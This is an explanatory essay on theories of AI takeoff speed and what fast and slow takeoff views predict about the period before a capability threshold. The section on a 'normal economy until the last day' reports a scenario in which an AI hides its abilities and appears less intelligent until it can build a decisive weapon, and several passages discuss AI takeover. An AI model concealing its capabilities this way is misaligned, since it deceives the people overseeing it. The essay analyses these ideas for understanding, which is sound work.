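# What theories of AI takeoff say about the period before a capability threshold

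## What do "takeoff" and "capability threshold" mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, along with its effects on the world. Researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI have argued since the 2000s about how long this transition would take, whether one system or many would go through it, and how much the world would already have changed when it began. Most of their theories include a capability threshold, a level of AI capability at which the nature of growth or risk changes. The pre-threshold period is the time when AI systems are improving and in use but still below that level.

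Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy institute RAND, lists eight in current use. One requires only that a system do most economically valuable work as well as people do, while another requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work.

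Many theories connect the two through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each gain brings the next one sooner, the result is an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is willing to explain how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

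Good started with a machine that already surpassed every human at every intellectual task. Later writers set a lower starting point. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, people usually imagine the loop beginning once AI is human-level at some tasks, such as AI development. This may happen well before anyone recognizes the AI as human-level in general.

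A loop of this kind does not necessarily lead to an explosion. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, gives three conditions for an explosion in software. Further improvements must not become harder to find too quickly, there must be no ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, and the bottleneck must be a lack of intelligence rather than a physical process that can't be sped up.

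### Three measures of speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by how long it takes. His interval starts when a system is roughly human-level and ends when it is strongly superintelligent, meaning vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett's catalog of the competing usages, gives Bostrom's categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom cared about these lengths because of what people could do during the takeoff. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each system before building a stronger one, but over hours nobody can do much, and a great deal depends on who has the system when takeoff starts. Some critics would prefer to measure the interval by how much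 safety work can be done in it, though that is harder to measure than time.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed defining takeoff speed by world economic output rather than by what the AI can do. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would mean an economy unlike any on record. Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks cruder versions of AGI will come first and be almost as useful. Barnett points out that the definition doesn't cover the case where world output never doubles within a single year. He calls this "no takeoff" and notes that people could still eventually build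 superintelligence.

Other writers ask whether progress stays on trend, rather than how long takeoff lasts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend. The group measures the jump by how many years the old rate of progress would have needed to match it. In 2007, chess programs made such a jump, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Single advances worth more than ten years are rare across all technologies, and AI Impacts had verified only around five. Barnett defined a continuous takeoff as the opposite case, in which powerful AI arrives roughly along the path that past progress would have led people to expect.

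The weakness of extrapolating from past progress is that the result depends on which period is used. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have missed the Industrial Revolution, while someone who looked further back and saw a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, might have seen it as on trend.

These definitions also differ in what they measure. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed" (how quickly AI improves around the human level) from "impact takeoff speed" (how quickly its effect on the world grows). Bostrom's definition measures capabilities, while Christiano's doublings measure impact. The continuity test applies to either and can give a different result for each.

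### One history, several verdicts

An invented history makes the difference concrete. Suppose world output has been growing at 3% a year, and then this happens:

| Year | Growth in the year | Output at year's end (start = 100) | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 112 | In January, AI replaces the programmers at the leading AI company |
| 2 | 16% | 130 | AI takes on part of the work in most offices |
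| 3 | 22% | 159 | The same, in more of the economy |
| 4 | 28% | 203 | In July, AI takes over AI research |
| 5 | 60% | 325 | In January, AI reaches human level at everything; three days later it is strongly superintelligent |
| 6 | 120% | 714 | Superintelligent AI runs much of industry |

This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test because output doubled over years 1 to 4, before any twelve-month doubling began. It is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's test, since three days separate human level from strong superintelligence.

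To apply the continuity test, suppose the gain made in those three days would have taken twelve years at the previous decade's pace. If a single new algorithm produced the gain, AI Impacts would call it a large discontinuity. If the gain came from thousands of small improvements, each after a slightly shorter wait than the last, AI Impacts would not strictly call it a discontinuity, although it would look much like one to an observer.

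Bostrom's and Christiano's classifications can also differ in the opposite direction. If growth stays at 3% through year 4, the three days become two years, and output doubles within a year at the end of that period, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate and Christiano would call it fast. At least one participant in the online discussion of these terms expects something similar. If AI arrives soon and improves itself through software alone, he doubts that world growth will reach even 25% a year before AI is very superhuman.

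So a single label covers several separate beliefs, and people may agree on some of them but not others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts the best-known positions this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with fast takeoff, expects both an intelligence explosion and a sudden jump around human level even without self-improvement. Christiano expects the explosion but not the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but he foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, much faster than Christiano's four-year doubling.

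### Which threshold?

Human-level ability is the oldest and vaguest of the thresholds. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labor. Part of that gap exists because the two milestones are different kinds of event. A machine can exist in a laboratory before any firm uses it, and firms can use it for years before it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish capability, deployment and social transformation. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

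In theories built on recursive self-improvement, the full automation of AI research matters more. "Full" needs a definition here too, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, offers a scale based on what would happen if the people vanished. Farming, for example, uses many machines but would produce nothing without people. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it can keep some output going by itself, however badly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed it up, as in chess. Cotra thinks AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, she writes, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time.

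In other theories, the threshold is the ability to transform the economy, often defined as a tenfold acceleration of growth, which from today's rate would mean about 30% a year. Another threshold is the point of no return, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes as the time when human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. Unlike the others, it depends on people as much as on machines, because a government that understands what is happening and can act on it delays that point. Mowshowitz doubts that either the point of no return or the start of recursive self-improvement will be one identifiable moment, but he finds both useful to talk about.

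The most detailed set of milestones in current use belongs to a small forecasting group. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, names these among others:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** It can do all of an AI company's coding work, and so replace the entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** It can also match the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It automates AI research completely.
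- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group writes "AGI" in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this is what it means, which is a good deal more than most definitions of AGI demand.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** Its lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional.

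In 2026 the group restated the first two as choices a company would make. An Automated Coder is now an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the arrival of a SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Taken literally, this is easier to satisfy than the 2025 wording, under which a SAR makes all human researchers obsolete, because a company that would choose its AIs over its human researchers might still find those researchers very useful. The 2026 wording corresponds to parity on Cotra's scale, while the 2025 wording is closer to supremacy.

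The choice among these thresholds decides which years count as "before", so two people could agree about every entry in the table and still contradict each other about the pre-threshold period. In the invented history, the claim that AI changes the world little before the threshold is true if the threshold is the Automated Coder, because growth is 3% in the years before it. The claim is false if the threshold is the automation of AI research, because the economy has nearly doubled by July of year 4. If the threshold is human-level ability, the whole four-year boom comes before it. And if the threshold is growth of 30% a year, which no calendar year reaches until year 5, even superintelligence could arrive before the threshold.

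### The trouble with "slow"

Numbers aside, the dispute between "fast" and "slow" is about how useful AI is before it crosses the threshold. On the fast view, AI below the threshold changes the world little compared with what comes right after it, while on the slow view it has already transformed the world by then. The words "fast" and "slow" can mislead because they suggest dates, and neither view fixes one.

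Raemon, a longtime writer on the forum LessWrong, criticized the term "slow takeoff" in a 2024 post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Newcomers take the term to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. It actually describes a smoother path, which Raemon suspects would on average be quicker. If weak AI is already useful, people use it to build better AI, and the gains start to compound early. If AI stays useless until a late breakthrough, it can't help with that work until near the end. He worried that policymakers new to the subject would base their plans on this misunderstanding.

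The confusion goes back to Christiano, who popularized the term and happened to expect a takeoff that was both smoother and later, so for years people associated the two ideas. Christiano has also argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large impact to come further in the future. He had a point about what those people expected, but the definition doesn't tie smoothness to timing, so someone can consistently expect a smooth takeoff next year or an abrupt one in 2080.

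A smooth path can still be uncomfortable. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is at nearly the same height as the point a millimeter away.

Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". He would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but thought them too long to catch on. Readers of the post objected that "smooth" and "soft" sound reassuring, as if ordinary people would have time to keep up. Several wanted to replace the paired words with a start, an end and a length of time, which takes longer to say but makes clear which period is meant. One of them cares most about the period between when senior officials realize what is coming and when AI systems could take over the world if they tried, because governments could still take unusual steps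 that matter during that time.

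## What do arguments for fast takeoff say about the period before the threshold?

The dispute over fast takeoff developed in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected AI to arrive much as industry did, with many people improving many technologies over decades, each helping with the next, and no one able to name the moment it arrived. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, extra computing power and the AI's own help would carry it to superintelligence within a few years at most, and perhaps within hours.

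Yudkowsky's argument for fast takeoff depends on a claim about what happens when a mind can improve itself. Most later arguments either build on that claim or rely on a different source of sudden progress.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the claim in economic terms. It depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Progress compounds if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and stalls if it leads to less than one.

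He had two main reasons to expect high returns. The first is that farming, science and computers produced compounding gains over human history, even though nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could buy more hardware, run faster and rewrite its own algorithms. The second is that, judging by the fossil record, intelligence does not seem to become drastically harder to improve near the human level. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size also supports this view. When a mutation let hominids do the same thinking with less energy, natural selection could have shrunk the brain to save energy. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used.

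The jump comes when an AI starts using its intelligence to improve itself. Evolution put fairly steady outside pressure on hominids, while a self-improving AI drives its own improvement, and does so more strongly as it gets smarter. Yudkowsky concluded that any such AI either "bottlenecks", stalling without outside help, or "breaks through" into a fast explosion. Some minds would lie on the border and improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he thought the border could be narrow, and that a mind on it would be moving toward the explosion anyway.

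This implies only that AI below the threshold does little to improve itself, though it could still be useful for other things. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "greatly uncertain" what signs of competence the AI would give even between the start of the intelligence explosion and superintelligence, and he set the question aside.

How much could happen beforehand depends on how high the threshold is. Good had started from a machine better than everyone at everything. Yudkowsky thought that was far more than necessary, since natural selection had produced human intelligence with no foresight at all. His median guess lay somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run faster, and an AI with the gifts of the mathematician John von Neumann, sped up and following many lines of thought at once. If the explosion starts near the bottom of this wide range,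 AI just below the threshold is a clever programming tool that most people have no reason to notice. If it starts near the top, companies will already own machines that do computer science about as well as the best people, and will very likely put them to profitable use.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky compares the threshold to the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Every chain dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows without limit if k is above 1. Fermi's team used neutron-absorbing rods to keep k below 1 in its pile of uranium and graphite, then pulled one rod out six inches at a time. At each step the neutron count rose and leveled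 off. After a last pull of twelve inches, k was 1.0006 and the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

In 2013 Yudkowsky offered the nuclear pile as a simple process to start from and said he was not arguing by analogy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he used it to argue against Christiano, who had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that way, giving the example of two piles with neutron multiplication factors (k) of 0.999 and 1.001, which are built almost identically but behave completely differently.

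The arithmetic supports him, given enough time. Start with one neutron and count every neutron in the chain that follows:

| Rounds of splitting | Total at k = 0.999 | Total at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

The two piles still look alike after 100 rounds, so whether the crossing seems sudden depends on how long a round takes. Fermi's pile was slow because its chain reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, 1,000 rounds of AI self-improvement would take 83 years at a month each, but six weeks at an hour each. Yudkowsky's fast scenario therefore has both a k well above 1 and quick rounds, with the AI rewriting its code or renting more computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

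However, neutron activity in the pile rose well before the threshold. Uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves, releasing a few stray neutrons, and a pile below the threshold multiplies these by 1/(1 − k). That is a factor of 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Fermi's team watched the neutron count level off at a higher value each time k increased. If human researchers take the place of the stray neutrons, AI could double the pace of research and later multiply it by ten before reaching the threshold. Research would show little acceleration beforehand only if k jumped from well below 1 to well above it. Yudkowsky had separate reasons to think this might happen. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough, or an incautious group, excited by early results, might rerun a promising design with a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

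Alexander doubts that the example fits AI. He argues that nothing in a mind corresponds to wasted neutrons, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is "critical" in some sense. He imagines Elon Musk with his brain replaced by an equally capable computer that he can edit, and supposes that the first breakthrough takes Musk a year and adds one IQ point. The second might take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion happens only if the gain in intelligence outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and even then progress is slow in the first year.

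### Chimpanzees and humans

Of Yudkowsky's arguments, the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is the most relevant to the period before the threshold. Its premises are that the two brains share nearly all of their design, that relatively few genetic changes separate them, and that only humans have been to the Moon. In this argument, humans achieved so much more because their intelligence is more general. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also build a nuclear plant, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor practiced. Some modest addition to the chimpanzee design made humans capable in all those fields at once.

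If AI development follows a similar path, a system without the addition has most of the technology but very little of the impact, so this argument implies a quiet period before the threshold. Alexander uses evolution to roughly estimate its length. Animals with brains have been evolving for about 500 million years, and humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago. Scaled to the history of AI research since 1955, seven million years come to about one year. He calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", but if it held, AI would be at chimpanzee level about a year before it reached human level. Since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

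Yudkowsky listed the main complications himself in 2013. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn. Any credit for the Moon landing that goes to population size and writing can't also go to the individual brain. The ability to accumulate knowledge may also be a one-time gain that AI can't repeat, because humans have already made it. He replied that humans may be only just over that threshold, since minds that could copy whole skills into one another would accumulate knowledge far better. But he also said the first small amount of that ability might bring most of the benefit, and he left the question open.

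The intermediate species also had significant abilities. *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and it spread across most of the Old World. Christiano's own objection is that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. Yudkowsky agreed that this should change the shape of the curve but saw no reason it should make the curve smooth.

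### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* is more general and makes no use of chimpanzees. He wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group post by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, lays out the premises of Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff. The argument depends on optimization power, which is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance, which is how strongly the system resists improvement. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance probably holds steady or falls. Optimization power rises, at first because success attracts money and people. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Optimization power then grows with the AI's ability, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence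 probably follows within minutes to years.

The formula applies to AI at any level, so it also covers the period before the crossover. Suppose human effort is constant, the AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance doesn't change. When the AI supplies a tenth of the total effort, progress is 11% faster than people could manage alone. At the crossover, where it supplies half, progress is twice as fast, and at nine-tenths it is ten times as fast. Under these assumptions, total effort doubles at regular intervals, with no abrupt change at the crossover. Going from a tenth to a half takes about 85% of one doubling interval, so the crossover comes ten months after the AI's share reaches a tenth if total effort doubles every year, and six days after if it doubles every week.

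Bostrom did not use the formula this way. He measured takeoff from human level, and his few remarks about weaker systems explain how people might miss progress rather than how much impact to expect. Observers might lump all subhuman AI together as stupid and fail to see it improving. Or a project might have everything in place except one key insight, which would make the last step suddenly easy once found. Grace replied that key insights rarely matter that much, and that the same argument would apply just as well to any other technology.

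Her sharper objection is that developers would probably have already used two of Bostrom's sources of easy progress to reach human level. Bostrom says a human-level AI could read the whole internet at great speed, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. Neither requires human-level intelligence. If developers had already used both, part of the jump would happen before the threshold. Language models did develop this way, with enormous amounts of text and hardware going into systems well below human level.

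She also thought the feedback would start out weak. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, it would save 0.05% of their time and make its next improvement 0.05% faster. To reach the crossover, a project has to produce most of what it needs for its own work, which hardly any organization does.

### A normal economy until the last day

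Yudkowsky gave his fullest description of the pre-threshold period in 2021, while commenting line by line on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He therefore disagreed with Christiano's description of fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In his view, no economist would ever record a year of 3,000% growth.

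In this account, world output stays on trend partly because laws and institutions limit what people can do with better AI. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time if testing and approval take as long as before. Flawless machine translation would not remove the other barriers to trade and foreign labor. Governments that wanted to double output could already allow open borders and more house building, and Yudkowsky expected them to obstruct AIs that build houses too. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that self-driving cars may still not be on general sale when AI ends the world.

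Other reasons concern what AI systems and their developers would choose to reveal. An AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions meant would still get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. A small gain in ability would therefore produce a large change in behavior. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan is to spend a year appearing less intelligent than it is. Developers might also keep quiet about a system that would attract unwelcome attention but couldn't yet do what they built it for. Yudkowsky also expected laboratory prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale.

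None of this requires a jump in ability, because capabilities could rise smoothly while regulation and concealment kept them out of the economic statistics. The argument about regulation is strongest for houses, medicines and cars, and much weaker for software. AI research, which Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion depends on, needs few permits. His reasons therefore give more support to the claim that the economy would look ordinary before the threshold than to the claim that AI companies would.

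He also wrote that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might look in hindsight like a forerunner of powerful AI, but was not transforming society because it was below a "social-transformation threshold". He made a similar point about DeepMind's programs for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was a forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to begin replacing other methods, and even it had not yet changed much outside the laboratory. This explanation is close to circular, since any AI that has not transformed society is below such a threshold by definition. The phrase gets its content from the further claim that AI passes from negligible to overwhelming impact in one short step, and that claim needs separate evidence.

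### The missing 5%

Yudkowsky looked for that evidence in other inventions. He took Christiano to be assuming that a system with 95% of a later system's technology should have at least 10% of its impact, and he thought history was full of counterexamples. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. The Chicago pile was nearly critical an hour before it reached criticality, but it wasn't producing much power.

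A technology can improve smoothly on one measure and abruptly on another. Alexander illustrates this with an imagined AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, but when it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Someone who later finds the right measure will see steady growth throughout.

Yudkowsky was explicit that he was offering counterexamples to a piece of reasoning, to show that a nearly complete technology *need not* have a large impact. They don't show that the forerunners of powerful AI will have little impact. He picked his cases to make the point, and some of them compare a winning company or currency with its rivals, where success attracts further success whatever the technology. AI Impacts searched for jumps more systematically and found that large ones are rare, although it measured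 performance rather than effects on society.

A commenter on the debate compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam locomotive with an essential part missing. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h. Once someone fits the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. It never cruises at 20, because people can't push that hard and a working engine is already speeding up. In this analogy, an AI that is 95% complete is like an engine without pistons. The comparison illustrates Yudkowsky's position, but it assumes that an incomplete AI provides no power of its own, which is what he needs to show.

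Another commenter pointed out that real steam engines developed differently. The early ones were wasteful and could do little except pump water, and it took about a century before one could pull a train. Each major design, from Savery's to Newcomen's to Watt's, was more efficient than the last and had more uses. A third reader answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that first versions are always worse than later ones, but how much they can do in absolute terms depends on the technology. The first atomic bombs were crude but still destroyed cities. By that reasoning, whether early AI resembles a mine pump or a bomb depends on facts about computer science that we can't learn from either comparison.

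### If language models are a dead end

The arguments so far leave open whether current AI is an early version of the AI that will cross the threshold. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that it is not. He argues that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that a different and far more efficient kind of AI will.

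Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He reads the neuroscience as showing that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, and the whole brain design fits into a rather small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets with that same design. He concludes that a fairly simple "core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it yet. Language models do without it by imitating human writing, which gave them impressive abilities quickly, but Byrnes expects them to stop improving near the level of what people already know. A brain-like AI could not take that shortcut. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games, because getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a great deal of work and getting it far beyond that level takes very little more.

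From this he estimates that the new kind of AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent with between zero and 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. He puts the gap at two calendar years at most, and doesn't rule out that a single training run could cover it all. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls sharply, so effort doesn't need to rise. Self-improving AI would shorten this already short period further.

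Byrnes also argues that the burden of proof is on those who expect a slow takeoff. Something would have to hold the AI back after it becomes impressive and before it becomes superintelligent, despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think what that would be.

Byrnes expects the new AI to have almost no effect on the world before the threshold, because its developers will hardly use it, let alone sell it. Training might need no more than one gaming graphics card, so they will have little need for revenue to pay for computing power. Their engineers' time will also be better spent improving the AI than preparing the current version for customers. Superintelligence then arrives in a world "not wildly different from today's", with better and cheaper language models that people take for granted. Byrnes expects nothing like Christiano's four-year doubling beforehand.

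Byrnes defends only half of this prediction. His premises imply that the new kind of AI will have little early impact. His claim that language models will also fall short of transforming the economy depends on a limit to their capabilities, which he believes in but declines to argue for. If he is wrong about that limit, the jump could still come, but in a world that language models had already made much stranger. The later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses whether nearly full unemployment would come before or after the new kind of AI.

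Language models could also help researchers find the new kind of AI. Byrnes expects them to help only the way Google and programming libraries do. If they help more than that, AI would speed up progress toward his threshold in the years before it. He isn't sure he would care, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

### Do these arguments model only the last step?

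Some of them do. The table sorts them by what they imply about AI's impact before the threshold.

| Argument | Source of the jump | Impact before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on reinvestment, with the nuclear pile | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement | Silent |
| Effort divided by difficulty | AI takes over most of its own improvement | Silent |
| The missing 5% | A last component completes the system | Silent; shows only that impact could be small |
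| The steam locomotive | The same | Assumes almost none |
| Chimpanzees and humans | A modest addition makes a mind general | Predicts little |
| Regulation and concealment | AI becomes able to evade people's control | Predicts normal economic growth |
| A new kind of AI | A simple core of intelligence, quick to develop once found | Predicts almost none from the new AI; assumes a modest amount from language models |

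The two arguments with something like a mathematical mechanism, reinvestment and Bostrom's fraction, include no prediction about the period before the threshold. Extending their arithmetic to weaker AI gives a gradual speedup of research unless some quantity jumps. The predictions that little will change before the threshold come from separate premises about evolution, institutions or undiscovered algorithms, and a person can accept the mechanism while rejecting all of those premises. Christiano takes roughly this position, since he expects an intelligence explosion without a sudden jump around human level.

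Yudkowsky and Byrnes do not think their conclusions about danger depend on a quiet period before the threshold. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not rule out weaker AI having huge impacts. He imagined a company earning a great deal from a superhuman translator for six months before the end, and said that everyone still dies. Byrnes considers the possibility that mediocre AGI spreads around the world for five years, and he still expects a far stronger system to come along and overpower it. Their conclusions are the same either way, which helps explain why they spend so little effort describing a busy period.

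The predictions that proponents of fast takeoff do make about this period are mostly limits on how much will happen, such as no four-year doubling of output. They say little about which jobs AI would take over or how much it would speed up research. Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky's world and Christiano's look the same until the end, which would make the dispute impossible to settle in advance. But in their conversation, the two disagreed about at least one development before then. Christiano said he expected spending on AI research to reach something like trillions of dollars, with massive growth in chip manufacturing and revenues probably in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky answered that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

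## How do slow takeoff theories describe that period?

Proponents of slow takeoff describe the years before the threshold in more detail than proponents of fast takeoff do, because they expect much of the change to happen then. Hanson reached this view by looking at how innovation usually works, and Christiano by asking what people would do with an AI that fell just short of the threshold.

### Many small innovations

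Hanson thinks AI progress consists of many small advances, and he was already arguing this ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a mailing list post, quotes him as saying that if half a dozen big insights produced most of the progress, someone could fit them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. In practice people need years of reading and experience, so he concluded that lots of little insights matter more.

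If Hanson is right, no final insight separates weak AI from strong AI. Each advance makes some product a little better, other firms buy or copy it, and the gains build up across the economy instead of inside one laboratory. He expects growth to become enormously faster eventually, but he doubts that one project will get far ahead of all the others.

Hanson's other argument is based on the long record of growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he says that many dozens of influences on growth have appeared, faded or changed in importance over the last few million years, but growth rates rose greatly, suddenly and lastingly only three times. If "many dozens" means sixty, that is one rise for every twenty influences. He grants that AIs able to redesign minds on purpose would be new, and he would accept better odds for self-improving AI if there were reason to think it an unusually powerful influence.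 But he distrusts reasons that rest on what he calls "unvetted" abstractions.

The argument is weakest where it infers gradual progress from the complexity of minds. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaking organization, suggested in notes of a conversation with Hanson that a fairly small set of learning algorithms could produce all the complexity of a very capable AI. Large language models fit this suggestion quite well. In 2021 Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 against Hanson because it could do many things that Hanson would have expected to require separate specialized tools. That is evidence against many separate tools, but it is weaker evidence against many small innovations, which may all improve the same system.

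### Christiano's argument

Christiano's case for slow takeoff doesn't depend on how complicated intelligence is. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would.
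3. So extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world that is already changing very fast.

Christiano supports the first premise by observing that it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody manages the worse version first. He adds that investors would have reason to fund the worse version. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, since its owner would have had six months of absurd profits.

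Christiano answered several arguments for a jump by pointing to an intermediate case. For example, he argued that since today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast to deploy, there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. Some people expect a jump when AI first becomes *universal*, meaning able to keep learning until it can do anything. Christiano replied that if universality is so valuable, developers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak.

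In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected programmers to get "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up coding very significantly well before the end of this period. He guessed that once AI's output in a given field matched that of people, its impact would take about a year to double, not a few weeks.

Suppose people in a field produce a constant amount each year while AI's output doubles every year. The field's total output grows by 11% in the year ending two years before AI's output equals people's, by 33% in the year ending when they are equal, and by 50% in the next year. Growth speeds up quickly around the crossover, but it doesn't jump.

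AI research would go through the same change, and its gains would speed up further AI research. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within twelve months of the first. No real process could keep halving the interval forever, but the example shows how fast Christiano's "slow" takeoff becomes.

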